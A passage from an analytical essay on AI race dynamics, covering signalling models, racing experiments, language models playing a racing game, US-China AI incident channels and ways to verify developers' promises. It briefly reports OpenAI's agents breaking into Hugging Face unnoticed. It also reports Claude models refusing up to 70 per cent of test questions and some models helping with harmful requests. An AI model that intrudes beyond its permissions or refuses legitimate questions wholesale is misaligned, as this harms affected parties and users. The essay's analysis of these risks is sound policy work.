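But warnings are voluntary in the model, and an advanced lab has more to lose if a rival chases it. Suppose that warning raises a lab's payoff by 4, being chased lowers it by 3 if the lab is advanced and by 1 if it is not, and preparing the report lowers it by an amount that varies from 0 to 12. If Birch accelerated after every warning, so many advanced labs would stay silent that only 44 per cent of warnings would come from them, and Birch would do better not to accelerate. If Birch never accelerated, 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and Birch would do better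 to accelerate. In equilibrium, 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced labs, and Birch accelerates after about 61 per cent of warnings.

A warning can still be worth giving. In the example, the defenders' response lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and an accelerating rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the danger if Birch accelerates after fewer than three quarters of them. Ding proves that if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely, because the lab has no reason to publish a warning that does more harm than good.

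Outside rewards for warning, such as subsidies, publicity or legal protection, can undo this if they are too large. A small reward helps because a lab that considers only its own losses will warn too seldom. A large one produces more warnings but also makes Birch more likely to accelerate after each. In the example, raising the reward from 3.25 to 6.25 increases the share of dangerous findings that labs publish from 21 to 38 per cent. Birch then accelerates after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could warn. A regulator that checked only the number and accuracy of warnings would think the policy had worked.

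Ding's remedy is a confidential channel through which a lab can warn defenders without its rivals finding out. Some advanced labs use it even though it reaches fewer defenders. With this channel, in the version with the smaller reward, Birch accelerates after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and warnings reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much as they did without it. The calculation assumes that the channel does not leak.

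There is little evidence that real companies respond like this. After Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave vetted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published test results for Mythos, so its rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning. In a clearer case, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a rival's breakthrough. However, starting a mathematics project is not the same as skipping safety tests.

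Ding also cites models of how gaps in what racers can observe affect the risks they take, including a 2026 model by Biais and colleagues. Those models take the gaps as given, whereas in Ding's model a lab decides what its rival will see.

### What do people do when they can see everything?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which players recruited online were matched in pairs. After every round, each player saw the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race. This is far more than any AI company knows about its rivals.

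An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward instead of one. A player who won or tied after making unsafe moves might lose everything they had earned, and the chance of this grew with the share of their moves that were unsafe. The experimenters set the maximum chance at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves from round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
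| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Players were somewhat more cautious when the maximum was 60 per cent than when it was 10 per cent, but raising it to 90 per cent made no measurable difference. Before the race, each player also showed their appetite for risk by choosing one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often they played unsafe.

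The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe move. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis does not account for how players opened the game (p = 0.11). For players who had just been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. Position is also partly a result of earlier choices, since players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

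A rival's last move predicted players' behaviour much better than their position in the race did. This suggests that information about how rivals act may matter more to people than information about who is winning. Players tended to copy what they saw, so this information could push them towards either safe or unsafe moves. More than half of all moves were unsafe, so players who watched their rivals mostly saw unsafe moves to copy. If most players had started out safe, seeing each other's moves might have helped to keep them safe.

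The experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have been better or worse, because the experimenters didn't hide anything from any group. The stakes were also small. The winner's prize was worth £2, and an unsafe move endangered only the player who made it.

### Do language models race in the same way?

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. People chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

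The models also responded to different information. Pham and colleagues estimated how much each piece of information contributed to predicting a player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the total for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players contributed most, at 44 per cent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position.

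Instructions mattered more than either. Describing the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised a model's rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. If a company asked a language model how to respond to a rival, the advice might therefore depend heavily on which model was used and how the company described itself.

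It is also unclear how well the seven models followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven may have made similar errors. If they lost track of who was ahead, their choices cannot show how a well-informed player would use that information.

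### What happened in 43 simulated races?

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, which they can announce or keep secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

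When all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as possible. Players also used secrecy to deceive one another. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then continued in secret. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, and espionage was widespread. When the American and Chinese teams negotiated late in the game, they usually failed to find an arrangement that satisfied both. Some of their hasty agreements ended in cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

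The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and made agreements with rigorous verification. Even then, the facilitator usually had to roll dice to decide whether the most advanced AI was safe.

These games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions during play, and then wrote the study with a fourth colleague. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and some came from conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The game is also designed to teach people about such risks and puts players in race-like conditions. Nobody assigned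 some groups to public research and others to secret research, so the racing may have had little to do with openness.

### Which information should rivals share?

Developers could reveal what they can build, how carefully they are building it, or what they intend to do. The models that warn against openness deal almost entirely with the first of these, capability. In these models, revealing capability is safer when one side is far behind, when luck still matters a lot, or when neither side greatly fears the other's success. Keeping it private is safer in a close and decisive race between hostile rivals.

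Whether a gap counts as large depends on how much time precautions take. Epoch AI estimates a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. Suppose that both countries know about the gap, that each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, and that the better team always wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader could then take every precaution if together they required seven months or less, but only 58 per cent of them if they required a year. Publishing the estimate could therefore make a race safer if precautions are quick and more dangerous if they are slow.

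An agreement to reveal only large gaps would not solve the problem. If an outside body compared Alder's and Birch's capabilities and promised to speak up whenever one was far ahead, both would take its silence to mean that they were close.

These findings are not a reason to hide safety conduct, because the racers in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu choose their safety levels without first seeing each other's choices. A developer that could see its rival taking precautions might pass its trust threshold and take them too. In the experiment, people paid more attention to what their rival had just done than to who was ahead. Revealing conduct works best when most developers are careful and their rivals don't realise it, which is also when misperception is most harmful. If most developers are careless, revealing their conduct could encourage the rest to be careless too.

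A developer can't easily reveal its conduct without also revealing its capabilities. If Birch publishes its results on a test of dangerous hacking skills, Alder learns both that Birch runs the test and how good its model is. An outside tester could give away less by stating only that Birch had run the agreed tests and met the agreed limits. But if the tester added that Birch's model had needed the strongest safeguards, Alder would learn that Birch was ahead, much as it would from the warnings in Ding's model.

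Revealing peaceful intentions could lower the danger even in a close race, because enmity depends partly on what each developer expects the other to do if it wins. Suppose Alder leads by 0.3 and both capabilities are public. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent if enmity is 1, 40 per cent if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 0.3 or less. Alder and Birch could therefore make the race much safer by convincing each other that the winner would share the benefits and leave the loser alone. However, a developer that meant to dominate its rival would make the same promise, and enmity would rise if the rival learned of its real plans.

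## Can direct communication prevent misreadings?

If Birch misreads something Alder has done, Alder can call and explain. This costs far less than inspections, and both governments and companies have tried it. But a developer that had cheated would give much the same explanation as an honest developer, so Birch still has to decide whether to believe Alder.

### When is a promise believable?

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such messages can be useful, which some economists deny, but don't always lead people to the best outcome available, although others assume they do. They offer two tests for a statement about what the speaker plans to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing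 if the speaker has a reason to do as promised once the listener believes it.

Two friends who want to eat together can agree on a restaurant by talking. Neither has any reason to lie about where they are going, and once one has set off, the other wants to follow. A promise of caution in a prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition. Alder has a reason to lie, because it wants Birch to be careful whatever Alder itself plans to do, and it will defect even if Birch believes the promise.

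Farrell and Rabin use the example of two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, to show that in a trust dilemma the same promise passes one test and fails the other.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis promises to hunt stag, and Calliope believes her and does the same, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But Artemis would make the same promise if she secretly planned to hunt rabbits, because she would get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 if Calliope also hunted rabbits. Calliope therefore learns nothing about Artemis's plans from the promise, an objection Robert Aumann raised in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). She should be wary, because with these payoffs hunting stag is her better choice only if she is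 more than 87.5 per cent sure that Artemis will do the same.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. One reason to agree is that a hunter gains by lying only if she doubts that the other will believe her. If Artemis is confident that Calliope will believe her, she does best by telling the truth.

Aumann's objection applies to most AI races, since a developer that plans to race nearly always gains if its rival slows down. But a developer with some reason to exaggerate can still convey some information by speaking vaguely. Suppose Alder has completed between 0 and 100 per cent of an agreed safety programme, and Birch thinks every figure equally likely. Alder wants Birch to believe a figure 10 points above the true one. If Alder gives an exact figure, Birch will subtract 10, so Alder will add 20, and soon Birch will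 learn nothing from the number.

But Alder can credibly tell Birch whether it has completed more or less than 30 per cent. Birch will then guess the middle of the range, 65 or 15. If Alder has completed 20 per cent, it would like Birch to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so Alder tells the truth. If Alder wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, Birch would learn nothing even from this rough statement. The example follows a model by Crawford and Sobel, which Farrell and Rabin use to show that the closer two parties' interests are, the more precisely they can communicate.

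Talk can also fail between parties who both want an agreement but prefer different ones. Alder might want a shared standard based on hacking tests, while Birch might want one based on the computing power used in training. If each sincerely announces that it will use the standard it prefers, they still have no shared standard. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment with a similar conflict, in which players coordinated much better when only one of them could speak.

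### Do people tell the truth about their mistakes?

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested cheap talk with 312 people in Nottingham. The participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one move in eight, as in the noisier sessions of the earlier Harvard experiment. In half the sessions, players also had to send a message each round stating which move they had chosen. The computer delivered every message correctly, but only after both players had moved, so players could use the messages to explain a move but not to coordinate it.

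Cooperating gave the partner either 2 or 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up. Two players using simple strategies could sustain cooperation at the higher benefit if each expected the other to cooperate, but at the lower benefit only if they could see each other's intentions.

| Benefit to partner | Messages | Meant to cooperate in first round | Meant to cooperate across all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
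| 2 times the cost | No | 47% | 33% |
| 2 times the cost | Yes | 60% | 44% |
| 1.5 times the cost | No | 39% | 25% |
| 1.5 times the cost | Yes | 28% | 21% |

At the higher benefit, messages clearly increased cooperation. At the lower benefit they seem to have reduced it, but the fall is only marginally significant in the first round (p = 0.063) and could easily be chance across all rounds. Arechar and colleagues suggest that players who had little reason to cooperate found each other's claims hard to believe and became more suspicious.

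Most messages were honest (78 per cent with the higher benefit and 68 per cent with the lower), but more than nine in ten players lied at least once. In nearly all the lies, a player who had defected claimed to have chosen cooperation. Players who defected on purpose admitted it about 60 per cent of the time, more often than Aumann's argument would predict.

This candour made the messages informative. At the higher benefit, players meant to cooperate 44 per cent of the time overall, but about 67 per cent of the time when they said they had meant to. At the lower benefit, the figures were 21 and 39 per cent, so most such claims were false but still informative.

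Excuses were much less reliable. When a player's move came out as a defection and the player claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true only 24 per cent of the time at the higher benefit and 8 per cent at the lower. The 24 per cent is still more than double the share of all defections that were accidents, which works out at about 10 per cent. An excuse should therefore have made the partner less suspicious, but the defection was still probably deliberate.

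Players judged excuses partly by what the other player had done before. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the next round.

| Partner's last two rounds | Benefit 2 times the cost | Benefit 1.5 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and called it an accident | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
| Defected twice and called both accidents | 16% | 7% |

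A good record combined with an excuse earned forgiveness about half the time when the benefit was higher, but a repeated excuse earned very little. AI companies that judged each other's explanations this way would be more likely to forgive a first lapse than a second.

In one respect, communication is more reliable in the game than in an AI race, because the computer told players whenever it had reversed their own move. A player who claimed an accident therefore knew whether the claim was true. A developer that doesn't know its own risks can be honest and still wrong, so talking does little to correct that kind of error.

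Direct communication can help more with a misread move, which contrite tit-for-tat players cannot recover from on their own. If Alder could convince Birch that it never skipped a test, Birch would see that its retaliation had been a mistake, and both could go back to cooperating.

### What did the Cold War channels do?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about half a day to reach Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, later known as the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side wrote in its own language and had time to translate carefully.

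The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could have mistaken this for American intervention in the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

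The message was easy to believe because the Soviet navy could soon see where the aircraft went. A message about motives was harder to check. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter publicly called this false, since Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan leader who had supposedly invited them.

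A hotline is also useless if nobody knows there is something to explain. During Able Archer 83, American leaders had no reason to send reassurance, because they did not yet know how far the Soviet alert had gone.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often shadowed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other and from shining searchlights at each other's bridges. Captains used agreed signals to announce what they were about to do, and each side gave three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them.

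Reasonable evidence suggests that this worked. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a clash. In 1985, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two governments had also improved in the early 1970s, which probably accounts for part of the decline. But the agreement survived when relations later worsened, and the navies kept meeting even after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner in 1983.

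It did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, off Crimea, two Soviet warships bumped two American warships to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The Americans had entered to assert a right of passage, so each side understood what the other was doing.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) cites this sort of precedent in considering rules for uncrewed military vehicles in Asia, noting that even adversaries have agreed on how to manage encounters. The naval rules depended on conduct that a captain could see, so when a Soviet ship pointed its guns at an American one, both crews knew it had broken the agreement. AI developers can rarely see each other's conduct that clearly.

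### What if nobody answers?

The United States and China have had direct lines for decades but have a poor record of using them in a crisis. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and Chinese officials left the US ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

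Chinese officials had reasons other than broken equipment to stay silent. In a centralised system, an official may not dare to answer before the leadership has decided what to say. The Chinese government has also withheld contact to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also think that making close encounters safer encourages the United States to send more ships and planes near China's coast.

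This silence can cause another misreading, because Chinese officials may leave a call unanswered either while they wait for instructions or while they prepare to retaliate. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian (2025) describes the AI rivalry as a security dilemma and calls on both countries to keep official channels open even during crises. However, Xiao works at Tsinghua University and does not decide whether officials answer those calls.

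### How did the US-China AI channel come about?

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round took place before President Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

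Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless, according to Lim and Kok. Twelve days later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

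Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up an AI safety channel between the US and China. They also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

The U.S. and Chinese governments described their AI agreement in slightly different words (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two texts probably mean the same thing, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. But nobody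 has yet built superintelligence as researchers define it, so if the American text were read literally, there would be no incidents to report through the channel.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

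Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent defended the restrictions and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

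By 5 December, there was no public sign that the dialogue promised for November had held its own session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What would an alert have to achieve?

The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

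*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce misreading without limiting what either side builds. The agreement includes no enforcement or verification, and it does not slow AI development or change who is ahead. Lonergan therefore thinks it should not be judged as arms control. Her standard for success is lower but fair, since the hotline did not reduce the number of nuclear weapons either.

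Others want more from the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for safety agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. According to the paper, both ideas are too ambitious for the next phase.

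Chinese scholars who have commented mostly favour starting small. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require the countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He recommends named contacts, a common way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Tsinghua CISS suggests beginning with misuse by criminals and other non-state actors, where the two governments' interests conflict least. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao worries more about malfunctions, warning that "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent." Xiao proposes joint exercises on such failures and talks on terminology, which might at least settle what counts as an "SI incident".

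Farrell and Rabin's tests suggest that the timing of an alert matters more than its wording. Suppose again that an American company's model has broken into a Chinese government database, and that Chinese investigators put the chance that it was an accident at 20 per cent. An explanation that comes only after Beijing complains is not self-signalling, so the investigators' estimate should stay at about 20 per cent.

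A warning is much more convincing if it arrives before Beijing has noticed anything, because a spy would rarely give himself away. If Washington would volunteer a warning after 70 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of spying operations, an early warning should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that the breach was an accident from 20 per cent to 78 per cent. The channel also makes silence more suspicious, because Washington could have used it to give an early warning. If Beijing discovers a breach that nobody reported, its estimate should fall from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

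An honest government could easily fail to send the warning. It might not know about the breach, or, if the threshold is vague, it might consider the breach too minor to report. Even Australia, an ally, heard about the Medicare breach only months later. Companies run most of the systems that could cause such an incident, yet Lim and Kok note that the proposed channel leaves out the private sector. Requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own government would make other governments less likely to misread silence on the channel.

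If the threshold for sending an alert were very low, officials would receive one every day and stop reading them closely. The best threshold also depends on how much time the danger leaves for a call. A false report like the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship leaves only minutes, while a badly tested model leaves weeks.

Regular meetings might make it more likely that someone answers. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue based partly on the military maritime talks the United States and China set up in 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The maritime talks were among those China cancelled in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue designed the same way could also stop during a dispute over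 Taiwan, when a misreading would be most dangerous.

### What may competing companies tell each other?

AI companies in the same country face fewer diplomatic obstacles and already share some warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Little of this information becomes public, so outsiders cannot tell whether sharing it has ever corrected one company's false belief about another. All six companies are American, which limits what the forum can do about misreadings between the United States and China.

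American antitrust law limits such conversations by forbidding competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a warning about a security flaw carries little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement between two companies to delay their next models by six months would be much riskier, because it would keep products off the market.

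A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument, although a court might treat a narrow technical safety standard more leniently.

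Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." An offer to slow down AI development if a rival does the same has the same form. A firm making this offer would want its rival to accept even if the firm itself planned to cheat, so by Aumann's reasoning the offer should achieve nothing. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support this policy. If talk can help firms keep prices high, it can probably help them keep safety standards high too, and regulators then have to work out whether firms are discussing prices or safety.

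Developers could get round the problem by talking through a third party. Farrell and Rabin point out that a mediator can collect private information from both sides and pass on only what each needs. A government could do this for AI companies, and would be well placed to notice if two of them had made the same discovery.

Something of this kind may have happened in late 2026. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not explain how each learned of the other's discovery.

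To rule out likely misunderstandings, the companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the government wants everyone to adopt, and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Several of those standards are based on lattices, so a reader who connected the papers with the announcement might have decided that switching was pointless. The companies also made the announcement together, so neither had to guess from the other's announcement how far behind it was. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, which gives other rivals less information.

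However, cooperation was easy in this case. Both companies depend on the same cryptography and are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, so neither gained by misleading the other about the danger. They also promised to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. Each would probably want the other to keep that promise even if it broke its own, and neither can confirm from the statement alone that the other is keeping it.

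Foreign governments are in an even weaker position. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was genuine and saw no immediate threat. The joint statement does not mention China. Chinese officials could read in it that two American companies had told the US government about flaws in codes that much of the world still uses, and that the public faced no immediate threat. To check the second claim, they would need the methods, but publishing those would help anyone who wanted to break the codes.

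## Which kinds of transparency can show that a rival is keeping its word?

Birch can check a promise from Alder only if it comes with a standard that someone can measure, an observer both sides accept, and a procedure for settling disputed findings. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" has none of these. A promise to hold back any model that scores above a set limit on agreed hacking tests at least has a measurable standard, because an outside tester could repeat the tests and compare the scores with the limit.

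A developer can pass such a check and still be dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proving a model stays under a technical limit does not prove that the limit keeps anyone safe. If Alder and Birch have agreed on a poor test, both can keep their word and still release harmful models.

Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four parts. Once Alder has declared what it used its chips for, the verifier must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that the resulting models meet the agreed limits, that Alder's known data centres did nothing else, and that Alder has no hidden ones. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so excellent tests of declared models achieve little if nobody looks for hidden data centres.

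Researchers have paid less attention to disputes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and asked where enforcement would break down. They left to later research the questions of who would run the checks, what would trigger a response and how signatories would resolve disagreements. Without rules on these points, an unusual power-meter reading could start a dispute, just as a rumour could.

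### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What a developer claims to have done | Anything the developer hides or does not know | In use, and partly a legal duty |
| Outside evaluation | How a model behaves in someone else's tests | Models and records the developer does not share | In use, mostly on the developer's terms |
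| Whistleblower protection | What staff know and managers conceal | Dangers nobody has noticed, and secrets among a loyal few | Some legal protection exists |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Other buildings, and most of what the chips have computed | Possible now, but slow and costly |
| Accounting for computing power | Whether declared work matches what the chips could have done | Small discrepancies and hidden chips | Mostly at the research stage |

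California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models, and they report serious incidents, with deadlines as short as two days. Most large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

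Competitors never see much of this material, because the incident reports and most of what developers send to the AI Office are confidential. They do know that a company would be taking a legal risk by lying. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

A reporting duty cannot make a company reveal what it has not noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that the nonprofit evaluator METR later investigated. At least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

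Rivals can also test each other's products. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models made few factual errors in one set of tests, partly because they refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. Anthropic's praise for o3 is especially believable because it came from a competitor. But the tests covered only public models, so neither company learned how carefully the other handled models it had not released.

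*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable but labour-intensive, and cites an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. An inspector who only counts servers would not notice that some had been replaced with dummies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an export-control case of this kind, in which three men linked to the server maker Super Micro were indicted. Prosecutors allege that they illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

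Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper first check, in which trusted servers measure how quickly a chip replies to a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler could cheat by hijacking one of the servers or using unusually fast lines. The check could run all the time, with inspectors visiting only when a reply looked wrong. Nvidia is developing the technology, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips.

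A chip's location does not show what it is computing. For that, Baker and colleagues propose checking whether a developer's declared work accounts for all its computing power. Suppose Birch has 10,000 chips running for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares work that would use 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 chip-hours could have gone to a secret project, but if the power meters are accurate only to within 5 per cent, the gap could also be measurement error. Ten months of such gaps would total 3 million chip-hours, more than the 2.8 million used in DeepSeek's final training run for V3.

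Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around such meters, and the security features built into chips, until engineers have done much more work on both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving a cluster, using equipment that does not depend on a processor both sides trust. The recordings would be evidence of what the cluster did, but someone would still have to judge whether the rules allowed it.

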